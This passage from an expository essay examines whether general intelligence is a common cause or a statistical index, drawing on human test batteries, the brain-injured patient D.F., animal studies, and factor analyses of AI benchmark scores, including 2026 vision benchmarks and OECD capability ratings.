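| Sampling | Tests that use the improved processes benefit | Tests that use the damaged processes suffer |
| Mutualism | Others improve a little over time | Others decline a little over time |
| Process overlap | Little spreads, unless executive processes improve | Little spreads, unless the injury affects executive processes |

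All four could be partly right. Van der Maas and colleagues combine sampling and mutualism in one network where some abilities have more links than others. If working memory had the most links, it might correlate almost perfectly with g without being a general intelligence.

### Intelligence as an index

In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) argue that if mutualism or sampling were true, g would be an index, like the Dow Jones average, and would cause nothing. Looking for a gene or brain area for g would then be as pointless as looking for a gene for health. Working memory and other components could still have a specific basis in the brain.

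No single set of components is the correct one for an index, so Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom regard the choice between indexes as pragmatic. They suggest judging a test by how well it predicts success in education, work or society. If a society came to value computational thinking more, testers could reasonably add it. Van der Maas and his colleagues also suggest that an index might include the number of books a person owns, since books may help abilities to develop. Their view revives the 1923 definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, which psychology students usually learn to regard as silly.

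Under this view, whether grasping belongs in the index depends on what the index is for. It might belong in a test for surgeons but not in one for translators. This is close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's position, but it assumes that there is no common cause, which they don't establish. The index could also summarise something real, just as a price index summarises prices that affect one another.

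The choice of model can change what researchers conclude about reading emotional cues. An earlier study, which treated *g* as a common cause, found that theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, depended on "not much more than *g*". Navarro and colleagues analysed a larger version of the same dataset, with complete scores for 278 students. The students chose words to describe the emotion in pictures of people's eyes and answered questions about awkward social situations in short stories. When they treated *g* as an index and examined its components, Navarro and colleagues found that the connection between *g* and theory of mind came mainly from language tests.

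These data can't show whether g in general is a cause or an index. The researchers took g from three college entrance tests, in mathematics, English and reading, so two of its three components were verbal. Both social tests also required reading. But the study shows how "emotional skill depends on g" can mean that people with good verbal skills do better on verbal tests about emotions.

### Do different batteries find the same g?

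Different batteries of tests can produce almost identical g factors, which one might not expect if g were only an index. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) reports on 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart or members of those twins' families. They took 42 tests from three batteries designed by different groups of psychologists. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale. The g factors extracted from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

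*Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests the same?* also reports strong correlations between the general factors from different tests, in five samples of 83 to 200 young people.

However, this agreement doesn't show that g is a cause. If any two tests correlate at 0.45, for whatever reason, the totals from two different batteries of 14 tests will correlate at

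14 × 0.45 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.45) ≈ 0.92.

Factors from two test batteries can agree even more closely than total scores, because they leave out much of what is specific to each test. Sampling would produce the same agreement if both batteries drew widely on the same pool of processes, and so would mutualism if both covered the same network of abilities.

An index can predict things without causing them, so g's ability to predict exam results and other outcomes doesn't settle the question either. A price index, for example, helps to predict wage demands, but workers ask for more money because of individual prices.

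To save time, Johnson and colleagues left out several tests from the original batteries, including Aiming, Auditory Ability and Social Perception, which are among the tests most relevant to using the hands, hearing and understanding people. The agreement they found is therefore between batteries with little or no coverage of grasping, speech and reading emotional cues.

*Still just 1 g* (2008) provides better evidence about manual skill. 500 Dutch seamen took five test batteries, which together included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal tests. The g factors from four of the batteries correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher. The fifth battery had only four reasoning tasks, and the lowest correlation involving its g factor was 0.77. Adding dexterity tests evidently doesn't have to change g much.

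But g can stay the same because factor analysis gives little weight to new tests that correlate weakly with the rest. So whether grasping belongs with the other abilities again depends on the dexterity tests' own loadings.

A simple total can't discount new tests in this way. Suppose that cognitive tests correlate at 0.45 with one another, and that tests of manual and emotional skill correlate at 0.2 with them and with one another. The totals from two batteries of ten cognitive tests would correlate at 0.89. If half the tests in one battery were manual or emotional, the correlation would fall to 0.80, and if all of them were, it would fall to 0.53. The batteries would still partly agree, but the choice of tests would affect individual rankings much more than in Johnson and colleagues' study.

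### A proposal for two kinds of g

Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, argue that there are two g's, one a cause and the other an index. They start from a puzzle in data from 3,927 children and adolescents who had taken tests from six batteries. As broad abilities, fluid reasoning had a loading of 0.99 on g and acquired knowledge only 0.81. Yet individual knowledge tests had higher average loadings on g than individual reasoning tests did (0.71 against 0.66).

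They explain this by saying that fluid reasoning reflects a real cluster of processes, including working memory and attention control, which no single test can measure fully. This is their reflective g. Knowledge depends on how well many systems across the brain work together, and any broad test of vocabulary or information indicates it well. They think these systems give rise to a second, formative g, and that most tests would depend on both kinds.

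To test the proposal, they compared 12 knowledge tests with 12 reasoning tests. They found that 97 per cent of the possible links between knowledge tests were strong enough to count, compared with 55 per cent for reasoning tests. They also used genetic data from four studies to estimate how much genes influenced each test directly, rather than through the reflective g. These direct effects were slightly larger for knowledge tests, by 0.04 on average, but one study showed no significant difference.

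This is weak evidence for a second g. A simpler explanation for the puzzle is that knowledge tests resemble one another more than reasoning tests do. Dividing the average loadings of the tests by the loadings of their broad abilities gives about 0.88 for knowledge (0.71 ÷ 0.81) and 0.67 for reasoning (0.66 ÷ 0.99). Knowledge tests are closer to their own broad ability, which is enough to raise their loadings on g. The denser links between them may reflect the same similarity. The genetic results are more independent, but they are small and vary widely between studies.

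The distinction still helps us think about the four capacities, since some components of a construct can share a cause while others are ones people add to make an index. But we can't tell from the main dataset where grasping or emotional skill would fit, because its six broad abilities don't include them.

### A patient who could grasp what she couldn't describe

Brain injuries can show whether two capacities depend on the same mechanism. In the best-known case for seeing and grasping, carbon monoxide poisoning left a woman known as D.F. with visual form agnosia, an inability to recognise shapes by sight.

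In one experiment, D.F. faced a disc with a large slot that researchers could set at different angles. According to *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, her reports of the slot's angle were little better than guesses. But when she reached to put a card through it, her hand began turning the right way almost as soon as it moved. She also opened her fingers to suit the size of an object she was about to grasp, although she couldn't say how big it was.

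*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) describes the theory that these observations helped to inspire. One brain pathway, the ventral stream, builds the visual perceptions people can report. Another, the dorsal stream, uses vision to guide actions such as grasping. D.F.'s main damage was to the ventral stream.

One such patient is not enough to show that there are two systems, because describing a slot might be harder than posting a card through it. Researchers therefore look for patients with the opposite problem. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* contrasts D.F. with people who have optic ataxia, usually after damage to the dorsal stream, and who can describe what they see but have great difficulty reaching for it correctly. This is a double dissociation, in which each ability can fail while the other largely survives.

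The contrast was less clear than it first seemed. In *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, Hesse and Schenk (2013) report that D.F. reached and grasped poorly when objects were away from the centre of her vision. Either these movements need the ventral stream, or D.F. also has some optic ataxia. Later scans confirmed that she has damage in both streams.

In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), Thomas Schenk also questioned the original result. In ordinary grasping, D.F. touches the object at the end of each reach. Schenk found that her advantage in grasping disappeared without this feedback. As Whitwell and Buckingham explain in *Reframing the action and perception dissociation in DF*, his alternative account is that touch lets her calibrate visual cues she can still use, so her success doesn't require a separate representation of size for action.

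Schenk's critics could point to further experiments in which D.F. pretended to pick up a copy of a visible object beside the real one. Her fingers landed on the bare table, yet her grip still matched the object's size as well as healthy people's did. She seems to need to touch something, but not necessarily the object itself. Under natural conditions her grasping is slightly worse than normal but far better than her ability to report shapes. The case remains good evidence that recognising a shape and using vision to grasp it depend on partly different mechanisms.

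### Faces, language and the effects of brain damage

Developmental prosopagnosia is lifelong face blindness without brain injury. In *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia*, 30 people with the condition took a test of recognising unfamiliar computer-generated objects. They answered an average of 58 out of 72 questions correctly, and a matched comparison group averaged 57.

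However, the same paper cites a meta-analysis in which 80 per cent of people with face blindness also had trouble recognising familiar objects. That analysis counted people as impaired if they were either inaccurate or slow, by a fairly lenient standard. When only inaccuracy counted, by a stricter standard, the share fell to 22 per cent, still far above the 2.5 per cent expected in other people. Recognising familiar objects, such as cars, may involve learning from experience in ways that recognising new objects doesn't. Face blindness can therefore occur alone, but it often comes with other difficulties.

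People can also lose language without losing the ability to reason. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can hardly understand or produce a sentence but can still do arithmetic and solve nonverbal problems. So reasoning doesn't always require the ability to follow speech. Language may still be important for learning to reason, since these adults had used it for decades before their injury.

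In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability* (2021), Protzko and Colom use brain injuries to choose between explanations of the positive manifold. They report that damage to a small area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, impairs some abilities but not all. They think this counts against mutualism and process overlap theory, in which damage to one part should affect others. A common cause fits these findings better if each ability also has its own mechanism. A version of Thomson's theory also fits better, since an injury could destroy a few of his small processes and leave the rest intact.

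This argument dismisses mutualism too quickly. In the ten-ability example, an injury that permanently lowered one ability by two standard deviations would lower each of the others by only about a third of a standard deviation. A clinician could easily miss such a small decline in a single patient. Abilities might also need one another to develop but not to persist. To test mutualism properly, researchers would have to measure small changes across many abilities in large groups of patients.

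Studies of large groups also show that local brain damage can have broad effects. Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition disconnected*, studied 473 patients with damage to limited areas of the brain. The patients' scores on 23 tests were best described by a general factor plus separate factors for abilities such as language, memory and visuospatial skill. Lower scores on the general factor were associated with damage to several regions of the left hemisphere and the connections between them. After the researchers accounted for the general factor, the brain areas associated with the specific abilities overlapped less.

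The general factor and the separate abilities can thus appear in the same patients. But many of the 23 tests require patients to name things, repeat sentences or follow spoken instructions, and language usually depends more on the left hemisphere. Damage there could therefore lower many scores at once without affecting any general intelligence. Some patients with aphasia reason well, which is why this possibility should be taken seriously.

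### General intelligence in other animals

If other species have a general factor too, human schooling and language can't fully explain the positive manifold. Researchers have reported one in mice, as well as in the dogs, deer and orangutans mentioned earlier. Animals that learn one task quickly often do better than average on others, including tasks that use different senses or rewards.

The evidence for a general factor is less consistent in animals than in people. Some studies of chimpanzees have found a general factor, while others have found only narrower ones. Many animal studies are small. With 20 animals, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.66, so studies of the same species can easily disagree by chance.

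A general factor in animals may also have little to do with intelligence. A hungry animal will work harder for food on every task, and a bold one will approach unfamiliar equipment sooner. Researchers can measure and adjust for hunger and boldness, but it is harder to rule out a simpler ability to learn associations, which might explain success on many tasks that seem to require reasoning. Sampling and mutualism could also operate in animals, so a positive manifold in mice could have any of the same four explanations as one in people.

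Sarraf and colleagues suggest that their formative g might exist even in very simple nervous systems, such as that of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They think reflective g may have appeared about half a billion years ago, when arthropods developed more complex brains. Researchers have yet to test these predictions. Even if they are correct, we could not infer from a general factor among worms whether seeing and grasping belong together in humans, because that factor would summarise how worms differ on tasks that worms can do.

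### Separate mechanisms with a common cause

Separate mechanisms can share an earlier cause, as a person's two arms do, so evidence of separate mechanisms does not by itself refute a single construct, although it is often taken to. Genes, health or schooling could link abilities that use different parts of the brain. In that case g would be a reflective construct, even though no single mental process took part in every task.

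D.F.'s case therefore gives us good reason to reject one version of the claim that seeing and grasping belong together, namely that both depend entirely on the same visual process. We can't learn from her case how closely the two abilities correlate among healthy people, or whether the same genes influence both. Her case also matters little to someone who wants only an index, because an index can include abilities that share no mechanism. A person with D.F.'s injuries would get a low score for recognising shapes and a much higher one for grasping, and the total would depend on how much each counted.

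## Do AI test scores reveal one general ability?

The positive manifold among people may come from shared genes, schooling or brain processes. AI systems have none of these, so a general factor among them would need its own explanation. Researchers have looked for such a factor by treating large language models, the systems behind chatbots, like people taking a battery of intelligence tests.

### Models as test-takers

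A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One of the best known, MMLU, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics, including mathematics and US foreign policy. Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They can then correlate the columns and run a factor analysis.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) points out that models don't get tired, so a benchmark can have thousands of questions, which makes random error very small. Correlations between benchmarks should therefore be somewhat higher than correlations between short human tests, even if the underlying abilities are no more closely related.

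What a benchmark measures is usually less clear than what a human test measures. Psychologists try to define an ability and then write questions whose answers depend on it, whereas benchmark designers, in Federiakin's view, tend to collect as many examples of a skill as they can. No one can show that such a collection covers everything "mathematical reasoning" might include, so a benchmark's name is weak evidence of what it measures.

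It is also unclear what population the models represent. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the models available change quickly. A model's performance also depends heavily on its size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), and no comparable measure predicts human test scores so well.

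### A large general factor

The best-known early study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). According to Kearns, they started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and removed those that were too similar to others, which left 591. They first grouped the tests into separate abilities from the CHC model, but this grouping did not fit the data. A statistical model with one general factor and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge fitted well. The general factor explained about 66 per cent of the variance, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

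Ilić and Gignac interpret this factor as general achievement rather than general intelligence. They thought it resembled acquired knowledge and found little evidence of fluid reasoning. But either kind of factor would produce the same correlations, so distinguishing them requires knowing how new the questions were to the models.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. They took this as a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

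*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first principal component explaining 90 per cent of the variance among 19 models. These were the only models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The full table of published scores covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025, but 58 per cent of it was empty because developers don't report every score.

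A principal component is a weighted total of the scores, and the first one uses the weights that capture as much of their variance as possible. Unlike a factor, it makes no allowance for what is peculiar to each test, so its share is usually a little higher. When K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

of the variance. Five tests that correlate at 0.875 give 90 per cent. Even five unrelated tests give 20 per cent, and in a small sample chance correlations push the figure higher.

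All these shares are well above the 40 to 50 per cent usual for people, but this doesn't mean that models have more general intelligence than people do. The samples range from weak early models to the best of their time, and a wide range of test-takers raises correlations, as it did when one study of faces included adults of all ages.

### How release dates can produce a general factor

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything because developers keep improving them. This alone can create a positive manifold, in which scores on different tests all correlate positively, even if the abilities are unrelated.

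In the invented example below, four models come out each year. The first number is a model's score in mathematics and the second is its score in understanding speech.

| Year | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 35, 35 | 35, 25 | 25, 35 | 25, 25 |
| 2023 | 55, 55 | 55, 45 | 45, 55 | 45, 45 |
| 2024 | 75, 75 | 75, 65 | 65, 75 | 65, 65 |

Within any one year the correlation is zero. A model that is good at mathematics for its year is just as likely to be bad at speech as good at it. But the yearly averages rise from 30 to 50 to 70 on both tests. This shared rise contributes 267 units of variance to each test, and the differences within years contribute 25. Across all twelve models, the correlation is therefore

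267 ÷ (267 + 25) ≈ 0.91.

With five such tests, the first component would explain about 93 per cent of the variance, slightly more than Krakauer found. This could happen even if separate teams had improved mathematics and speech by unrelated methods.

Shared training data can also strengthen a general factor. Developers train most language models on overlapping collections of internet text. If every model learns from much the same mixture, few are likely to become unusually good at chemistry or bad at history, and they differ mainly in how much they have learned overall. Similarly, a general factor might look stronger among pupils who all followed one curriculum than among pupils who chose their own subjects.

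Many models also share ancestors, because developers often modify an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, or basic designs. Suppose one original model is good at both programming and translation, another is bad at both, and each has 50 slightly modified copies. The correlation between the two skills across the hundred copies will be close to 1, although the copies amount to only two independent cases. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) warns more generally that shared data or ancestry can make evidence look independent when it isn't.

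Scale also tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once, because models with more parameters, trained on more data with more computation, get steadily better at predicting text. Developers also work to improve their results on popular benchmarks. A company with a large budget can do this for all of them, so differences in budget could produce a pattern of scores that looks like a general ability.

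### Controlling for date and size

Researchers can remove the effect of release date by predicting each score from the date and analysing how far each model scores above or below the prediction. Krakauer did this by fitting a straight line for each of the five core benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in the scores. After the adjustment, all the correlations were still positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

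Release date therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it. In the invented example, the same adjustment would have removed the correlation completely. But the adjustment uses a straight line, which can't capture sudden progress, and models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. Some of the remaining 77 per cent may reflect those differences.

Kearns controlled for model size instead, using 4,395 models and 19 text tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include logical deduction, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

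This adjustment probably removes too little of the effect of scale. The number of parameters explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance in individual tasks, and it does not measure how long a model was trained or on what data. A better measure of scale might lower the correlations further.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is an illusion that stands in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 tasks found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variance. Kearns then added model size to the analysis and converted the scores with an S-shaped curve, because a model near chance or near full marks has to improve a great deal before its score changes much. With both changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

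But Kearns also analysed the converted scores without including size and got almost the same result: 41, 37 and 14 per cent. So the conversion seems to have split the factor, with little effect from size. The analysis also allowed the new factors to correlate, so a general factor could still exist above them, as in most versions of the CHC model.

It is also debatable whether researchers should control for model size. If differences in brain size were the whole cause of g in people, controlling for brain size would make g disappear from the data even though g was real. Similarly, if larger models are better at everything because they have more capacity to learn, size partly explains their general ability. Release date, by contrast, has no effect of its own on ability and only stands in for whatever developers changed over time.

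An experiment could separate these possibilities better than a statistical adjustment can. For example, researchers might train copies of one model on different amounts of programming and see whether the copies trained on more of it also improved at unrelated tasks. The leaderboard studies only compare finished models, and Kearns accepts that such data can't establish causes.

### Has the general factor become weaker?

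Krakauer argues that general ability in language models rose and then fell. He divided the models into periods and analysed each period separately, using four of the core benchmarks and leaving out the science test.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
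| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that companies at first all built larger models, which improved every skill together, and later began to specialise. Some newer models reason at length before they answer, and others rely more on tools such as programs that run code.

The apparent fall from 92 to 64 per cent compares eight models with only four, far too few to measure a general factor. Krakauer checked his other results by repeatedly shuffling the scores to remove any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models, the shuffled scores gave a first component of 64 per cent or more about one time in twenty. With four, chance would produce such a figure even more often. He couldn't apply this test to the last period, and describes that period's result as an observation that needs more data.

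A comparison on all five benchmarks is somewhat better. The share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models. By the formula above, the two shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71. But with seven models, an observed correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.95, so this fall could also be due to chance.

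Even a real fall might come from models nearing full marks rather than from specialisation. When most models score close to the maximum, their scores bunch together and the remaining differences are largely specific to each test. Suppose that general ability contributes 90 units of variance to each of four benchmarks and everything else contributes 10. The benchmarks then correlate at 0.9, and the first component explains 92.5 per cent of the variance. If later models differ only a third as much in general ability, its contribution shrinks to a ninth, or 10 units, while everything else still contributes 10. The correlation falls to 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and the first component's share to 62.5 per cent, although no model has specialised.

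When Krakauer instead added the models one by one to a single sample, the first component always explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in scores on the four benchmarks. Its share peaked at 95.5 per cent in early 2024 and ended at 93.3. This method hides changes among the newest models because the older ones remain in the sample. Still, using shuffling tests, he found no reliable second component in any sample large enough to test.

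Krakauer also reports that skills trade off against one another once general ability is removed. Of the ten remaining correlations between the five benchmarks, seven were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the method makes negative correlations almost inevitable. Subtracting a model's overall level leaves only its relative strengths and weaknesses, which must cancel out. With five tests that count about equally, the average correlation must be close to −1/4, whether or not the skills really trade off.

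Among the remaining correlations, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This suggests that models, like people, may have narrower groups of abilities below the general factor, although 19 models are too few to identify those groups.

### Do benchmarks measure what their labels say?

A correlation between a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark is evidence about reasoning and knowledge only if the benchmarks measure them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities and 39 meant to measure aspects of safety, such as bias or refusing harmful requests. They left eight benchmarks out of their main analysis because most models scored about the same on them or because formatting problems made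 the scores unreliable.

They used two standards from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should agree less (discriminant validity). Two thermometers, for instance, should give similar readings, but if a thermometer agreed just as closely with a barometer, we would doubt that both measured what their makers claimed.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks with different labels often agreed just as closely. Summarisation was the main exception. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict whether each model would get individual questions right. For pairs of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, assuming each model had two separate abilities rather than one barely improved the predictions. They conclude that the labels don't mark distinguishable abilities.

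This is consistent with a strong general factor, but it would also happen if a "reasoning" test mostly measured knowledge. The analysis didn't first control for the models' general ability, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, so it may have missed smaller differences like those in Krakauer's data. Reasoning and knowledge are also closely correlated in people, but psychologists have enough evidence to treat them as separate broad abilities.

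How a benchmark is scored also affects which models do well. Some benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, while others ask for free answers that another language model grades. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks labelled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label. When they divided the formats only into those graded by a language model and all others, sharing a label no longer predicted more similar rankings. If every test in a battery has the same format, the general factor may therefore partly reflect skill with that format.

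The benchmark BBQ is labeled a test of social bias, but models' accuracy on it turned out to be more closely related to their scores on reasoning benchmarks than to their scores on other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may choose John because it has learned a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

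The positive manifold also doesn't hold outside capability tests. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Both are desirable, but making a model more cautious improves the first and worsens the second. Desai and colleagues found much the same results for models released before and after October 2024, so the main patterns don't depend on one generation of models.

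### What the batteries leave out

The general factor in the 156-model analysis comes from these ten benchmarks:

- GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask difficult academic questions.
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.
- LiveCodeBench, SciCode and Terminal-Bench, which involve programming or using a computer through typed commands.
- IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions.
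- AA-LCR, which requires reasoning about long documents.
- τ-bench, in which a model converses with a user and operates software tools.

None of them tests grasping, understanding spoken language or reading emotion from a face or voice, and none is designed to measure visual perception. The other batteries have the same gaps. The sarcasm-detection task in Kearns's data comes closest to testing the reading of emotional cues, but the models receive only written sentences. In another task, the model has to identify the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce, which it can do without seeing an image.

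Haznitrama and colleagues found a hint that adding vision could matter. They gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, puzzles with a missing piece, as images. Scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.09), but among the six models with scores on both, they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. With at most ten models, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also did worse with images than with text on all three of the researchers' tests, so the puzzles may have measured how well the models saw the shapes as much as how well they reasoned about them.

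To find out how strongly visual perception, grasping, speech and reading emotional cues load on the general factor in written tests, researchers need to score the same AI systems on written tests and on tasks that use these four capacities. For grasping, the systems must be able to control a hand.

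## Does a general ability in AI extend to seeing, grasping, speech and emotional cues?

The evidence for a general factor in language models comes almost entirely from written tests. To find out whether the factor extends to seeing, grasping, speech and reading emotional cues, researchers need to compare AI systems both with people and with one another. The first comparison shows which capacities lag behind, and the second shows whether systems that are better at one capacity also tend to be better at the others. The two findings are easy to confuse. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in counting objects in pictures. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although even the best model counts far worse than a child.

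### What the best models of 2026 can see

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about pictures, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The test included only questions that three people had all answered correctly. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly. It scored 27.5 per cent on the counting questions, and no other model did better on those.

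The scoring is generous, because a question counts as solved if any of three attempts is right. If every attempt at every counting question had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 10 per cent, since 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27. If the model instead solved the same questions each time, its success rate per attempt would be 27.5 per cent.

The choice of questions, on the other hand, makes the models look worse than they are. After the human checks, Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 questions that people find easy, and researchers drop 800 of those 900, its score falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent on the 200 that remain. The human score is also perfect by design. So the benchmark is good evidence that models still fail at some things people find easy, but not of how often they fail in everyday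 use.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a more ordinary human baseline. Its 388 questions are based on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In January 2026, adults scored 94.1 per cent and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7. In a pilot study, Gemini was also about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds. The gap with adults was especially large in following lines through a tangle, where they scored 89.5 per cent and Gemini 13.2. GPT-5.2, which did worse overall, scored 31.6 on that task. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models, so these scores show where models stood at the start of the year.

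Models are also better at recognising what is in a picture than at marking exactly where it is. In *MarrBench*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten models look at images and write programs that drew the answer, such as the outline of an object. The programs had no access to the images. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 65.2 points out of 100. Every model scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher for getting the content roughly right than for drawing it precisely.

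Tang and colleagues report these scores without a human baseline, and people would probably also be imprecise if they had to draw by writing code. But the difference matters for grasping, because a robot has to locate the cup's handle as well as recognise the cup. The patient D.F. had roughly the opposite problem. She could shape her hand to fit objects she couldn't recognise.

### The OECD's separate ratings

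The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published AI Capability Indicators that rate AI separately in nine domains. Each domain has a scale from 1 to 5, where level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. To reach a level, a system had to show most of that level's abilities consistently. Experts rated the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 in language; vision; creativity; and knowledge, learning and memory. They rated them at level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation; and robotic intelligence.

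The table below gives the ratings closest to the four capacities.

| Capacity | OECD scale and rating, November 2024 | Typical of this level | Typical of the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | Vision: 3 | Recognising faces, or guiding a self-driving car | Coping with large changes in lighting and appearance, and improving through feedback |
| Grasping | Manipulation: 2 | Moving toy blocks from a table to a container | Setting a table, or handling delicate materials |
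| Speech comprehension | Language: 3 (no separate rating for speech) | Interpreting meaning reliably, in most forms of input | Using context to interpret what someone means |
| Reading emotional cues | Social interaction: 2 | Detecting emotions through tone and context | Interpreting body language and inferring intentions |

These ratings are two years old, a long time in AI. The OECD said in *From PISA to AI* (June 2025) that it would update the scales in early 2026.

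The levels also don't share a common unit. Different experts defined the steps in each domain, so a 3 for language and a 2 for manipulation don't mean that language is one step ahead. The nine ratings also describe more than one system. The language rating refers to models such as GPT-4o, while a typical system behind the manipulation rating is a robotic arm in a factory. We therefore can't use the ratings to tell whether a system that is good with language is also good at handling objects.

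Even within one domain, systems with the same score can differ greatly. GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both received a 2 for social interaction. According to the OECD, GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and little ability to perceive social cues. AIBO had a body and basic social perception but was worse at solving social problems. Someone who cared mainly about noticing a person's mood might rank the two differently from someone who cared mainly about giving advice. This is the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe.

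The separate ratings are useful for practical comparisons because they show differences that an overall AI level would hide. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper, matches the ratings to the demands of different occupations and finds that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision.

### Grasping, speech and emotion are harder to compare

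Grasping has no equivalent of the 94.1 and 49.7 per cent in BabyVision. The OECD's review identified 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but none comprehensively covered the top two levels of its scale, which include unloading a dishwasher and helping someone dress. It described robots as good at many tasks like picking things up and putting them down, but poor with fragile or irregular objects in disorganised surroundings. This assessment reflects the state of the art in November 2024, so it may understate what robots can do now. A proper comparison would give people and robots the same unfamiliar objects and time limit.

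The OECD's language rating is little help in assessing speech because it combines spoken and written language with knowledge, reasoning and the number of languages a system covers. A system could get a high rating even if it misheard people in a noisy café. Humes found only a weak link between verbal comprehension and hearing speech in noise. Researchers could compare people with machines by giving both the same speech-in-noise test.

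The evidence on emotional cues is extensive but hard to summarise. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 298 studies, about a third of them on recognising emotions from text, faces, voices or bodily signals such as heart rate. The problems it lists include small and unbalanced datasets, cultural differences and a lack of standard measures. The same percentage score on two tests may therefore mean quite different things.

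Whether a system reads emotion from text, a face or a voice also matters. A good language model should recognise the sadness in a message such as "I can't believe she's gone", because the words reveal it, but the same model might be unable to interpret a slight tightening of the lips. In people, a single factor seems to cover reading emotion from faces, bodies and voices. That doesn't mean one does in machines, which may have learned from very different amounts of text and images.

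The OECD warns that people tend to think AI systems are socially responsive even when they aren't, so users' impressions are a poor substitute for tests. But Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* that a model may do well on a published test of understanding other minds because its training data included similar questions.

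### Moravec's observation

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He suggested that this was because our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve seeing and moving, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Seeing feels easy only because we don't notice how much work the brain is doing.

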